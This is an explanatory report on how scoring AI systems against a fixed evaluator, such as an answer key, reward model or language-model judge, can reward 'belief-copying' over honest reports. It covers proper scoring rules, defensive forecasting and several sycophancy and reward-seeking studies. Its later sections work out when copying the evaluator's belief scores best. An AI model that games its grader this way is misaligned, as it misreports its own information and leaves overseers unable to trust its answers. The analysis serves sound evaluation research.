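# When scoring against a fixed evaluator rewards copying the evaluator's beliefs

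## What is a fixed evaluator, and what is belief-copying?

Developers train and test AI systems by scoring what the systems say. The evaluator is whoever or whatever gives the score, such as a person with a rating form, an answer key, a second AI model, a statistical test, or a gambler who bets against the system's forecasts. Each evaluator reflects some view of what is true, and that view can be wrong. An evaluator is fixed if its view stays the same throughout the scoring. An AI system that can predict a fixed evaluator's view may be able to score well by belief-copying, which means repeating that view even when the system's own information suggests that the view is wrong.

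The worry is older than AI. Since at least 1950, people who score weather forecasts have looked for scores that a dishonest forecaster cannot exploit, and a branch of probability theory studies forecasters who know in advance what test they will face. Language models have made the problem a practical one, because developers now often use other models to do the scoring.

### One question, two probabilities

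Suppose the question is whether a river will flood a certain road by Sunday. The model has readings from upstream gauges that show high water on its way, and these support a probability of 0.9 that the road floods. Call this r, the model's belief. The evaluator has no gauge readings, only the fact that the road floods in about three weeks out of ten at this time of year, so its belief, q, is 0.3. The report, p, is the probability the model gives, which can be r, q or any other number from 0 to 1. If the answer must be yes or no, r corresponds to "yes" and q to "no".

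"Belief" is a term from economics here and implies nothing about an inner life. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the probabilities that a language model states when asked. The r in the example is slightly different. Because the model's stated number may not be honest, r is the probability supported by the model's information, whether or not the model states it.

The outcome is whether the road is under water or dry on Sunday. The verdict is the evaluator's ruling on the model's answer, and it can come on Friday, before anybody could know the outcome.

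### Three ways to score a report

The evaluator can wait until Sunday and score the report against the outcome, in which case its own 0.3 doesn't affect the score. Forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgment Open score forecasts this way, and weather services can too.

An evaluator can also rule on the answer itself. A school examiner with a marking key does this, and a pupil who is right where the key is wrong loses the mark. This happens in research too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the errors were in the experts' solutions and that the agent had been right on every one of those problems. It solved 49 of the 50. The same distinction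 applies here, with the correct answer as the outcome and the marker's judgement as the verdict.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine answers that graders had marked wrong. Of the 152 cases they examined on three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, they attributed four to model error. The other 148 were due to faulty questions, faulty reference solutions, or graders that failed to recognise a correct answer. One rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. These cases show that a grader's verdict can be wrong in routine use, even on questions with definite answers. They are not a fair sample of verdicts, since the audit covered only questions that one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had failed on every attempt, and faulty questions are overrepresented in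 that group. They also don't show copying, because the models mostly gave the right answer and were marked wrong.

The remaining way is to let the evaluator bet. A bookmaker who posts poor odds loses money to customers, and *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, turns this into a general test. A bettor gambles at the odds that the forecasts imply, and the bettor's winnings measure how badly the forecaster has done. In the road example, a report of 0.9 amounts to pricing at 0.90 a ticket that pays 1 if the road floods. An evaluator who believes 0.3 thinks the ticket is worth only 0.30, so would rather sell it than buy it. The evaluator's belief determines which side of the bet the evaluator takes, but who wins depends on whether the road floods.

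### Scores for probabilities

A report of 0.9 is neither right nor wrong on Sunday, so a score against outcomes needs some rule for grading probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score. Write y = 1 if the road floods and y = 0 if it stays dry; the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², and lower is better. A model with r = 0.9 that reports 0.9 expects to pay 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten, which averages 0.09. If it reports 0.3 instead, it expects 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.45. In general the expected penalty is

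r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = r. By its own estimate, the model therefore does best when it reports exactly what its information supports.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the plain distance |p − y|, the same model's expected penalty is 0.18 for honestly reporting 0.9 but only 0.10 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the squared-error rule to Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

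The guarantee depends on two conditions. A proper rule elicits the forecaster's probability of whatever event settles the score, so it elicits the probability of a flood only if the flood is that event. The report must also not affect the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. The prediction changes who dies, so the forecast with the best score may no longer be the useful one.

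A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. Calibration is weaker than accuracy. As Vovk and colleagues point out, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring all the information that bears on the particular case. The evaluator in the running example may be such a forecaster. If it gives a probability of 0.3 every week, and the road floods in three weeks out of ten, it is well calibrated, but anyone with the gauge readings can tell in advance which weeks it will get badly wrong.

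### Evaluators that are themselves models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) summarizes this as showing the system examples and telling it "more like this" or "less like this".

Training can require scoring far more answers than people have time to rate. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model does the scoring from then on. A language-model judge is a more general-purpose tool. It is a language model that receives an answer and instructions for grading it, often without a reference answer to check against.

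Language-model judges also make errors, which is why Chandra and colleagues decided against using one to compare formulas and asked for numerical answers instead. But judges are not always the worse choice. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, grader errors dominated on the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders, while the benchmark whose grader included a language-model judge had three grader errors in 22 cases. A judge with a reference answer only has to recognise a match, whereas a judge without one can rely only on its own belief. If it is asked on Friday about the road, its answer will be some version of q.

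### What counts as copying

Belief-copying means reporting q, or the answer q favours, because it scores well, even though r differs or favours another answer. In the example, a model that has the gauge readings is belief-copying if it says 0.3, or "no", for the sake of the score. Including motive in the definition makes it awkward to apply, because answers don't show motives. *Gotta Catch them all*, a 2026 paper on the modes of sycophancy (a model's excessive agreement with or flattery of its user), lists social harmony, deference to authority, uncertainty, strategic compliance and conflict avoidance as different reasons for the same agreement.

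The simplest way for a model to match the evaluator's belief without copying it is to honestly agree. If the gauges had shown low water, r might also have been 0.3, and a report of 0.3 would have accurately reflected the model's information. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) classifies agreement as sycophantic when the user's claim is false, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and as genuine when the claim is correct. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. This excludes cases where the model agrees with a false claim because it doesn't know better, which is a mistake rather than copying against its own information.

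When the evaluator and the evidence favour the same answer, the answer alone doesn't show which of them the model followed. Astral Codex Ten describes two rules, "tell the truth" and "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth", which fit a set of training examples equally well until the questioner makes a mistake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To measure what they call reward-seeking, acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, they had to build experiments in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants.

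Justified deference is harder to separate from copying, because another party's opinion is evidence. Suppose the evaluator is a road warden who has called a flood "unlikely" in 80% of the weeks when the road stayed dry and 20% of the weeks when it flooded. Based on the gauges alone, the odds of a flood are nine to one. The warden's "unlikely" is four times as probable in a dry week as in a wet one, so Bayes' rule cuts the odds to nine to four, or a probability of about 0.69, provided that the warden's mistakes are unrelated to the gauge readings. A model that then reports 0.69 is using the warden's opinion as evidence, not copying it. That opinion would justify a report of 0.3 only if "unlikely" were 21 times as probable in a dry week as in a wet one. So r has to account for the evaluator's opinion as evidence, and the 0.9 in the running example is the model's probability after it has done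 so.

Complete deference means adopting whatever probability the expert gives, which is reasonable with some advisers. But *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that the most popular versions of this principle become inconsistent when the expert is not certain of deserving the deference.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a bare assertion can happen to be true. So what the river does on Sunday does not settle whether the deference was justified. They also suspect that much apparent sycophancy is deference that gives evidence the wrong weight. In their tests, four frontier models adopted a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came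 from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models were simply trying to please the user. It is weaker evidence about whether they would try to please a mistaken grader, since they had been told that the score depended only on factual correctness.

*Pander Score* (2026) proposes measuring the slope of a model's stated confidence against the stance implied by the user's question, while keeping the proposition the same. A slope near zero means the stance makes little or no difference. A steep slope is a warning sign but cannot by itself distinguish copying from deference.

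Flattery is easier to distinguish from belief-copying. "What a perceptive question! The road will almost certainly flood" flatters the user but still reports r, while a bare "0.3" copies the evaluator's belief without flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a person's position from rating the person or their work, and finds that most excessive praise inflates the quality of the work. The difference also seems to exist inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and pushing along one changed that behaviour with little effect on the others. Flattery is also aimed at the user, while copying is aimed at whoever gives the score, and these are the same party only when users do the rating.

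Persuasion differs from belief-copying because it changes the evaluator's belief, not the model's report. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.9 and presents gauge readings that the evaluator hasn't seen before, and the evaluator moves from 0.3 to 0.8. A doctored chart might have the same effect, so persuasion doesn't prove that the model is honest. Persuasion also requires an evaluator that is still open to new information.

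### Two meanings of "fixed"

The simplest fixed evaluator has a frozen belief. Examples are an answer key and a reward model that developers leave unchanged during a training run. If such an evaluator's q for the road is 0.3 on Friday and the road floods on Sunday, its q is still 0.3 when the same question is asked again in the same words.

Forecasting theory mostly studies a different case, in which the bettor's rule is fixed but the bets change. For example, the bettor might keep a running total of floods minus forecast probabilities, betting on a flood when the total is above zero and against one when it is below. Suppose the forecaster says 0.3 for ten weeks and the road floods in seven of them. The total is then 7 − 3 = 4, so the bettor bets on a flood in week eleven. The rule is still the same, and the forecaster could have read it before week one. In *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*,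 Perdomo and Recht (2025) use the same running total to choose forecasts, which then correct past errors without any insight into the future. In the version that *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes, the bettor only has to announce each round's rule before that round's forecast, not the whole rule at the start.

This report uses "fixed evaluator" only for an evaluator whose beliefs are frozen, and calls a fixed betting rule by its full name. A forecaster can know either one completely in advance, but that knowledge has different uses. Seven floods in ten weeks leave the frozen evaluator's beliefs unchanged but lead the bettor to reverse its bet.

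## How can a forecaster leave a known bettor with nothing to win?

If a bettor commits to a continuous betting rule before the forecast comes out, a forecaster who knows the rule can prevent the bettor from profiting. Vovk and colleagues proved this, and their short proof also gives a forecasting method that requires no theory of the events being forecast. The forecaster works out how the bettor would respond to each possible forecast, then picks one at which the bettor has no profitable bet.

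### The game

The game has three players. Forecaster gives the probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality supplies the outcomes. Skeptic starts with a capital of K₀ = 1. In the road example, each weekly round goes as follows:

1. Reality announces any information that bears on the week, such as gauge readings.
2. Forecaster announces p, the probability of a flood, which is also the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the road floods.
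3. Skeptic announces a stake s, the number of tickets it buys. A negative s means that it sells.
4. Reality reveals y, which is 1 for a flood and 0 for a dry road.

Each ticket costs p and pays y, so Skeptic's capital changes by

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + s(y − p)

All the players see all the moves. Skeptic's only restriction is that it may not make a bet that could take its capital below zero. With a capital of 1 and a forecast of 0.3, it can buy at most 3.33 tickets (it loses 0.30 on each if the road stays dry) or sell at most 1.43 (it loses 0.70 on each if the road floods).

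In the earlier example, Forecaster says 0.3 each week for ten weeks, and the road floods in seven of them. If Skeptic always buys as many tickets as it has units of capital, each flood multiplies its capital by 1.7 and each dry week multiplies it by 0.7. It finishes with 1.7⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 14 times its starting capital.

### Why winnings count as evidence

If the probability of a flood were 0.3, a ticket would gain 0.70 three times in ten and lose 0.30 seven times in ten, which averages zero. Varying the stakes wouldn't change that average. Skeptic could still get lucky, but an inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob limits the chance of a large gain. If the outcomes follow the forecast probabilities, a bettor that never risks debt has at most a 1/C chance of ever multiplying its capital by C. So if the forecasts were right, the fourteenfold gain had at most a one in 14 chance. The limit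 covers the whole game, however long it lasts, so Skeptic can stop while it is ahead without weakening the evidence. But it has to choose its strategy without knowing the outcomes.

Jean Ville proved the converse. For any event to which the forecaster's probabilities give a chance below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that ends with more than 1/ε whenever that event happens. A standard statistical test rejects a hypothesis when something happens that the hypothesis makes very improbable, so every such test can be replaced by a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich when the test rejects. The argument that follows can therefore use a bettor in place of a statistician. But each strategy is only one test, so if Skeptic stays poor, a different strategy might still have exposed a fault in the forecasts.

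### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Skeptic must now announce a betting rule for the round before Forecaster moves. The rule is a function S(p) that gives Skeptic's stake for every forecast p that Forecaster might make. It must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the stake jump. In return, Skeptic may now go into debt. Skeptic's gain for the round is S(p)(y − p).

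Vovk and colleagues prove that Forecaster can always play so that Skeptic's capital never rises (K₀ ≥ K₁ ≥ K₂ ≥ …), whatever Reality does. The proof has three cases.

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Skeptic then bets nothing and gains nothing.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic buys tickets at a price of 1 that can't pay more than 1. It breaks even if the road floods and loses S(1) if it doesn't.
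- If S(p) is negative for every p, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing, so it breaks even if the road stays dry and has to pay out if it floods.

There is no fourth case, because a continuous function that is positive in one place and negative in another must cross zero in between.

The proof assumes nothing about Reality, which may see each forecast before choosing the outcome and may choose it to embarrass Forecaster. If a bettor ignores the record and every week buys below 0.3 and sells above it, the safe forecast is always 0.3, so bettors that respond to the record are more interesting.

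### Why the rule has to be continuous

The statistician Philip Dawid constructed a sequence of outcomes that defeats any forecaster who doesn't randomise. Each outcome depends on the forecast made for it. The event happens whenever the forecast probability is below 0.5 and doesn't happen otherwise, so the forecasts can't be calibrated.

A Skeptic that bets on this pattern buys one ticket when p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. It gains 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, so it gains at least 0.5 every round. The three-case proof does not apply here because the stake jumps from +1 to −1 at p = 0.5 without passing through zero, so no forecast keeps Skeptic from betting.

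If the rule is continuous, the stake must fall from +1 to −1 over some interval, however narrow, and Forecaster can announce the point where it is zero. Vovk and colleagues point out that when Reality plays Dawid's trick against their method, the forecasts approach 0.5. The forecasts are still uncalibrated if sorted exactly into those below 0.5 and those at or above it, but nobody who reads them to a limited number of decimal places could tell the two groups apart.

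A small amount of randomness also solves the problem. Say Forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5, and Reality must decide the outcome before the coin lands. If the event happens, Skeptic gains 0.501 when the forecast is 0.499 and loses 0.5 when it is 0.5. If the event doesn't happen, Skeptic loses 0.499 in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second. Either way, Skeptic's average gain is 0.0005 a round, and Forecaster can make that as small as it likes by moving the two forecasts closer together.

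Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proved a general version by blurring Skeptic's rule until it is continuous and then applying the original theorem. In that game Forecaster also bets against the random number generator. If Skeptic grows rich, Forecaster does too (to as close an approximation as one wants), which means that the generator's numbers weren't properly random. For yes-or-no questions, Forecaster needs to randomise between only two values, which can be arbitrarily close.

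Perdomo and Recht get a similar effect by rounding at random. If announced forecasts must be multiples of 0.05, a forecast of 0.88 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.6 and 0.85 with probability 0.4, so its average is still 0.88. The probability of announcing each value then varies continuously with the underlying forecast, even though the announced values jump.

### The simplest bettor

To use the theorem, Forecaster needs a Skeptic worth defending against. The last section's bettor, which bases its stake on the running total of floods minus forecast probabilities, tests whether the forecasts are right on average. Its stake doesn't depend on the current forecast, so the theorem gives the crude rule of forecasting 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative.

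Perdomo and Recht show that each forecast then repeats the previous outcome, provided the first forecast is 0 and Forecaster also says 0 whenever the total is zero. After the first week the total is y₁, so the second forecast is 1 if the road flooded and 0 if it didn't. The second forecast cancels the first outcome, which leaves a total of y₂, and the same happens each week. After T weeks only the last outcome remains uncancelled, so the average forecast differs from the frequency of floods by at most 1/T.

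No method can do much better on this test, because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast, making an error of 1/(2T) unavoidable. But suppose the road floods in odd-numbered weeks and stays dry in even-numbered ones. The forecasts are then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After any even number of weeks, the average forecast equals the frequency of floods, yet every forecast has been certain and wrong. The Brier penalty is 1 every week, the worst possible, whereas forecasting 0.5 every week would have given a weekly penalty of 0.25. Vovk and colleagues write that Forecaster "fulfils his task too well" in this kind of test.

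A slightly longer argument gives a weaker bound here but also works for more demanding tests. Write A for the running total before this week's forecast. After the outcome, its square becomes

(A + y − p)² = A² + 2A(y − p) + (y − p)²

The middle term is what a Skeptic would gain by staking 2A. A defensive forecast keeps that gain at zero or below, so the squared total grows each week by at most (y − p)², which is at most 1. After T weeks the squared total is at most T, so the total is at most √T and the average error is at most 1/√T.

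### K29: weighting past errors by similarity

A better test is calibration, which asks whether the forecasts are right at each level and not just overall. Vovk and colleagues started from a crowd of bettors, each watching a narrow band of forecasts. For every band, one bettor gambles that events happen more often than forecast and another gambles that they happen less often. Adding up their stakes and simplifying gives a rule that depends only on past errors:

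S(p) = Σ w(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), where w(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²)

The sum adds the errors, yᵢ − pᵢ, from all past rounds. Each error has a weight that is 1 when the old forecast equals the candidate p and falls towards 0 as the two move apart, at a rate set by σ. If events have happened more often than forecasts near 0.7 predicted, S(0.7) is positive and Skeptic would buy at that price. The method then moves to a forecast where nearby past errors cancel.

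Suppose Forecaster said 0.3 in the first round and the road flooded, an error of +0.7. In the second round it said 0.6 and the road stayed dry, an error of −0.6. With σ = 0.1, the stake is positive at 0.3, negative at 0.6, and zero at about 0.46, so Forecaster says about 0.46 next.

Vovk and colleagues find the zero by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. If S is positive at the midpoint, they discard the left half, and otherwise the right half. They repeat this ten times, until the interval is about a thousandth wide, and output its midpoint. The same search handles the other two cases in the proof without a separate check. If S is positive everywhere, the search always moves right and ends up next to 1, and if S is negative everywhere, it ends up next to 0.

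The method is called K29, after a law of large numbers that Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1929. Its first derivation took a limit informally. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, replaced this with a direct derivation, which is the squared-total argument above with weighted errors instead of plain ones. The weights can also take the available information into account. In the road example, errors from weeks with similar gauge readings would then count for more than errors from weeks with very different ones.

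Vovk and colleagues compared K29 (with σ = 0.01) to Laplace's rule on artificial data. After m outcomes of which k were ones, Laplace's rule forecasts (k + 1)/(m + 2), which is close to the frequency of ones so far. On 1,000 random bits, with ones and zeros equally likely, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable forecasts. The data then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They started to rise when the ones began, but stayed near 0.5 for a while before rising further.

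Laplace's rule adapts much more slowly because it gives every past outcome the same weight. If about half of the random bits were ones, its forecast would have fallen only to about 0.25 by the end of the zeros and recovered only to about 0.5 by the end of the ones. The comparison shows that K29 can follow a large, unannounced change in the data. However, it uses only one simulated sequence, and the changes in that sequence are unusually easy to detect.

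### Forecasts that look as if they generated the outcomes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general description of what defensive forecasts achieve. In cryptography, a string of digits counts as random enough if no feasible computation can distinguish it from a truly random one. The paper applies the same standard to predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years.

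*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) defines the basic version of outcome indistinguishability using distinguishers. A distinguisher is a test that takes a randomly drawn person's data and an outcome, then accepts or rejects. The outcome is either real, drawn from the person's true probability, or simulated, drawn from the predicted one. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable, to within ε, if every distinguisher in a chosen class accepts real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε.

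In the forecasting game there may be no true probabilities, so the comparison uses the actual sequence of outcomes. A test f(x, p, y) gives a number for each round's information x, forecast p and outcome y. The comparison is between the test's average over the actual outcomes and the average it would have given if each outcome had been drawn at random using the forecast probability. The forecasts are indistinguishable for that test if the difference between the two averages shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

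Perdomo and Recht show why defensive forecasting delivers this. Because y can only be 0 or 1, the difference between the test's actual value and its expected value in any round is

[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)](y − p)

This is the forecast error multiplied by a weight, so the forecaster passes the test by keeping a weighted sum of errors small. The squared-total argument shows how to do that for every test whose weight is a combination of features the forecaster tracks. The outcomes need not be random. Afterwards, one can treat them in those tests as if they had come from the forecasts.

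The tests therefore determine what the forecaster has to get right. Suppose that in 20 weeks with high gauge readings the road flooded 18 times, while Forecaster said 0.3 every week. Counting floods in high-gauge weeks and comparing the 18 with the expected 6 shows that those forecasts were too low, but a test of only the overall flood frequency might not detect the error. If Forecaster knows that the first test is coming and can see the gauges, it has to raise its forecasts in high-gauge weeks.

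Dwork and colleagues also distinguish tests by their access to the predictor, which ranges from outcomes alone to direct queries. They proved that tests with more access are harder to pass, and they argue that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query the algorithm as well as see its past predictions.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the online version to outcomes that are categories, numbers or lists of numbers. In one example, the method produces a joint probability distribution each day for the rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests compare the forecasts with the average rainfall in each state and with how rainfall in each pair of states varies together, taking weather measurements into account. The average discrepancy falls in proportion to 1/√T, whatever the weather.

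Each day's distribution puts all of its probability on 51 possible rainfall patterns. Actual rainfall isn't restricted to 51 patterns a day, so a test that looked for other patterns would immediately show that the model is wrong. The class has no such test, because its tests use only averages and pairwise products. Farina and Perdomo say that their guarantee doesn't make the model close to a true distribution, and that with arbitrary data there may be no true distribution.

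### Bookkeeping and knowledge of the future

Perdomo and Recht distinguish correcting the record from knowing the future. In their example, anyone can compute a basketball player's past success rate on free throws, and the computation is valid whether or not the next throw resembles the earlier ones. Expecting the rate to continue requires a separate assumption, which the data collected so far can't prove.

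The guarantees cover only how a finished record will perform on specified tests. A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject, and any particular forecast may be far from what the available information supports.

Defensive forecasting can still provide a useful guarantee if the evaluator chooses a demanding comparison. Suppose N experts give forecasts each week, and the bettor's rule penalizes Forecaster for doing worse than any of them. Perdomo and Recht show that Forecaster's average Brier penalty over T rounds then exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(N)/(2T). With ten experts and 100 weeks, that is about 0.012. Forecaster therefore does nearly as well as the best expert without knowing in advance which one it is, though its forecasts may still be bad if all ten experts are bad.

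In both cases the forecaster sees the outcomes. A frozen evaluator that never checks the outcomes gives the method no errors to correct, so the forecaster can learn from the evaluator what its rule is, but nothing about the road.

### More than two outcomes

With three outcomes, such as a dry, flooded or collapsed road, a forecast is a list of three probabilities, so the forecaster can't search for a zero along a single line. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable forecast exists in this case.

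Akimichi Takemura had found a still more general version in 2004, which *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls Takemura's lemma. Skeptic announces a payoff F(y, P) for every outcome y and every forecast P, where P is now a whole probability distribution. The payoff must be fair, meaning that its average is zero or less if the outcomes follow P. It must also satisfy a weaker form of continuity, and the set of possible outcomes must be compact, which for ordinary numbers means closed and bounded.

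In the proof, an imaginary opponent chooses the distribution Q that the outcomes follow, and φ(Q, P) is Skeptic's average payoff when the forecast is P. If Q and P are the same, φ is at most zero because the payoff is fair. By Ky Fan's minimax theorem, there is then a single forecast P* that keeps φ(Q, P*) at or below zero for every Q. This includes every Q that puts all its probability on a single outcome, so Skeptic can't gain against P* whatever the outcome.

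The idea goes back to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin on the theory of randomness. Levin considered tests that take a whole sequence of outcomes and a probability distribution, and give a large number when the sequence looks implausible under the distribution. For any such test there is a distribution under which no sequence looks implausible. This holds even for the universal test, which is as powerful as every computable test of this kind up to a constant factor, but Péter Gács later showed that no computer can calculate the resulting distribution for that test. Takemura's version is much more practical because it needs only one round's rule at a time.

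Finding the forecast can still take too long. Farina and Perdomo note that in many dimensions, finding a single safe point is intractable even for some simple betting rules. Their method draws the forecast at random from a small set of points and requires only that Skeptic gain almost nothing on average, a problem that computers can solve efficiently. Randomness, which was used to handle discontinuous rules in the yes-or-no case, also saves computing time here.

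### Defensive boosting

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses the same proof to build a practical forecasting method. Boosting combines many prediction rules, each only slightly informative, into a strong one. The paper's Defensive Booster maintains only one learner, while existing online boosting methods usually maintain a large collection.

Two tests take the place of Skeptic. The first checks whether any weak rule can predict the forecast errors. The second checks whether the forecasts can predict those errors, as they would if high forecasts were consistently too high. The method combines the two tests into a betting rule whose graph is a straight line, so it can directly calculate where the line reaches zero. If the line doesn't reach zero between 0 and 1, the method forecasts 0 or 1, as in the three-case proof.

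This method gives two guarantees. First, on any sequence of outcomes, its average Brier penalty is nearly as low as that of the best weighted sum of weak rules, with a limit on the total weight. Second, its error falls towards zero if, for every weighting of the rounds that isn't concentrated on too few of them, some weak rule beats chance by a fixed margin. Earlier methods offered only one guarantee or the other.

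Noarov and Roth tested the method on four real sequences in their recorded order and fixed all settings before looking at performance. The table shows the average Brier penalty for their method, for online gradient boosting with 100 learners, and for a combination of four boosting methods with 400 learners in total.

| Prediction task | Defensive Booster | Online gradient boosting | Combination of four methods |
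|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer takes a deposit | 0.0800 | 0.0791 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity price movement | 0.0772 | 0.1516 | 0.1006 |
| Flight delay | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupied | 0.0071 | 0.0159 | 0.0101 |

The Defensive Booster did clearly better than the 100-learner methods on two of the four tasks, tied on one and did slightly worse on the other. The 100-learner methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round. A single learner of the same weak type without boosting scored 0.1957 on electricity prices and 0.0396 on office occupancy. The Defensive Booster's forecasts were useful as well as defensible because the tests compared errors with real information about each case and every round ended with an outcome.

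## When does the best-scoring report equal the evaluator's belief?

When reports are scored against the evaluator's opinion instead of the outcome, the best-scoring report can be one the model has good reason to think is wrong. In the road example, the gauge readings support a flood probability of r = 0.9, and the evaluator believes q = 0.3. If the model knows both numbers, its best-scoring report depends on how the evaluator turns reports into scores.

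### Scoring by verdict

If the outcome settles the score, the model expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.45 for reporting 0.3. Now suppose the evaluator rules on Friday instead. Write v = 1 if it rules that the road will flood and v = 0 if it rules that it won't. A language-model judge often chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different rulings on the same question. Say that it rules "yes" with probability q. The penalty is (p − v)², and its expected value is

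q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is the earlier formula with q in place of r. The expected Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for copying and 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.57 for honest reporting. The Brier score is still proper, but it now scores predictions of a ruling, which the gauge readings don't help to predict.

An estimate of q is enough for the model to find the best report. If it assigns equal probability to the evaluator's belief being 0.1 or 0.5, its overall probability of a "yes" ruling is 30%, so 0.3 is again the best report.

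Some evaluators always rule for the side they find more likely. With q = 0.3 the ruling is always "no", and the best report is 0, which is further from the gauge readings than the evaluator's belief is. Reporting 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.09, and reporting 0.9 gets 0.81. An evaluator could also skip the ruling and use the squared distance between the report and its belief, (p − q)², as the penalty. Copying the belief then gets no penalty, while the honest report of 0.9 gets 0.36.

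A model gains less from copying when the answers are yes/no. If the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.9, both favour "yes", so the model can answer honestly and still expect the evaluator to rule the same way. Copying changes a yes/no answer only when q and r lie on opposite sides of 0.5, which is when the model's information suggests that the evaluator has picked the wrong side.

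### Scoring by bets

The last section briefly mentioned a bettor who ignores the record, always buying below 0.3 and selling above it. To make this precise, let the bettor buy c(q − p) tickets at the price p, where c is a positive number that sets the size of its bets. Its gain is c(q − p)(y − p), and the model's information gives this an expected value of

c(q − p)(r − p)

If c = 1 and the model reports 0.9, the bettor sells 0.6 tickets at 0.90 each. The bettor loses 0.06 if the road floods and gains 0.54 if it stays dry. A flood is nine times as likely as a dry road, so the bettor's average gain is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0. A report equal to r makes every bet fair, so the model loses nothing on average by being honest, but it does take on risk.

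If the model reports 0.3, the bettor doesn't bet. This is the only report that guarantees the bettor no gain. At any higher price, the bettor sells tickets and profits if the road stays dry. At any lower price, the bettor buys tickets and profits if the road floods. A forecaster who cares only about the worst case will therefore copy q, which doesn't require reading any gauges.

A forecaster who trusts the gauges and cares about the average does best by reporting 0.6, halfway between q and r. Its own expected gain is c(p − q)(r − p), and because the two distances add up to r − q, their product is largest when they are equal. The bettor then sells 0.3 tickets at 0.60, losing 0.12 in a flood and gaining 0.18 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.09. In effect, the forecaster is buying tickets that it values at 0.90 from someone who values them at 0.30 and sells more as the price rises. It would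 gain nothing at 0.90, where it would get many tickets but pay their full value, or at 0.30, where the bettor would sell none.

In the earlier example of 18 floods in 20 high-gauge weeks, a forecaster who said 0.3 every week would never have given this bettor a reason to bet, so the bettor's failure to win would show only that the two agreed.

A bettor whose stakes depend on past errors would behave very differently. Suppose the bettor uses the K29 rule of Vovk and colleagues with σ = 0.1, and the forecaster has said 0.3 for ten weeks, in nine of which the road flooded. The errors at 0.3 add up to 9 − 3 = +6, so this bettor now wants to buy at every price, and the only safe forecast is 1. If the road then stays dry for a week, the error at that forecast is −1, and the safe forecast moves to about 0.70. The forecaster is still only protecting itself against a known rule, but to do so it has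 to adjust its forecasts to how often the road floods.

### Random errors and predictable ones

Real evaluators make mistakes even when they do look at outcomes. Imagine one that checks the road on Sunday but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time, at random. The probability that it records a flood is

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r

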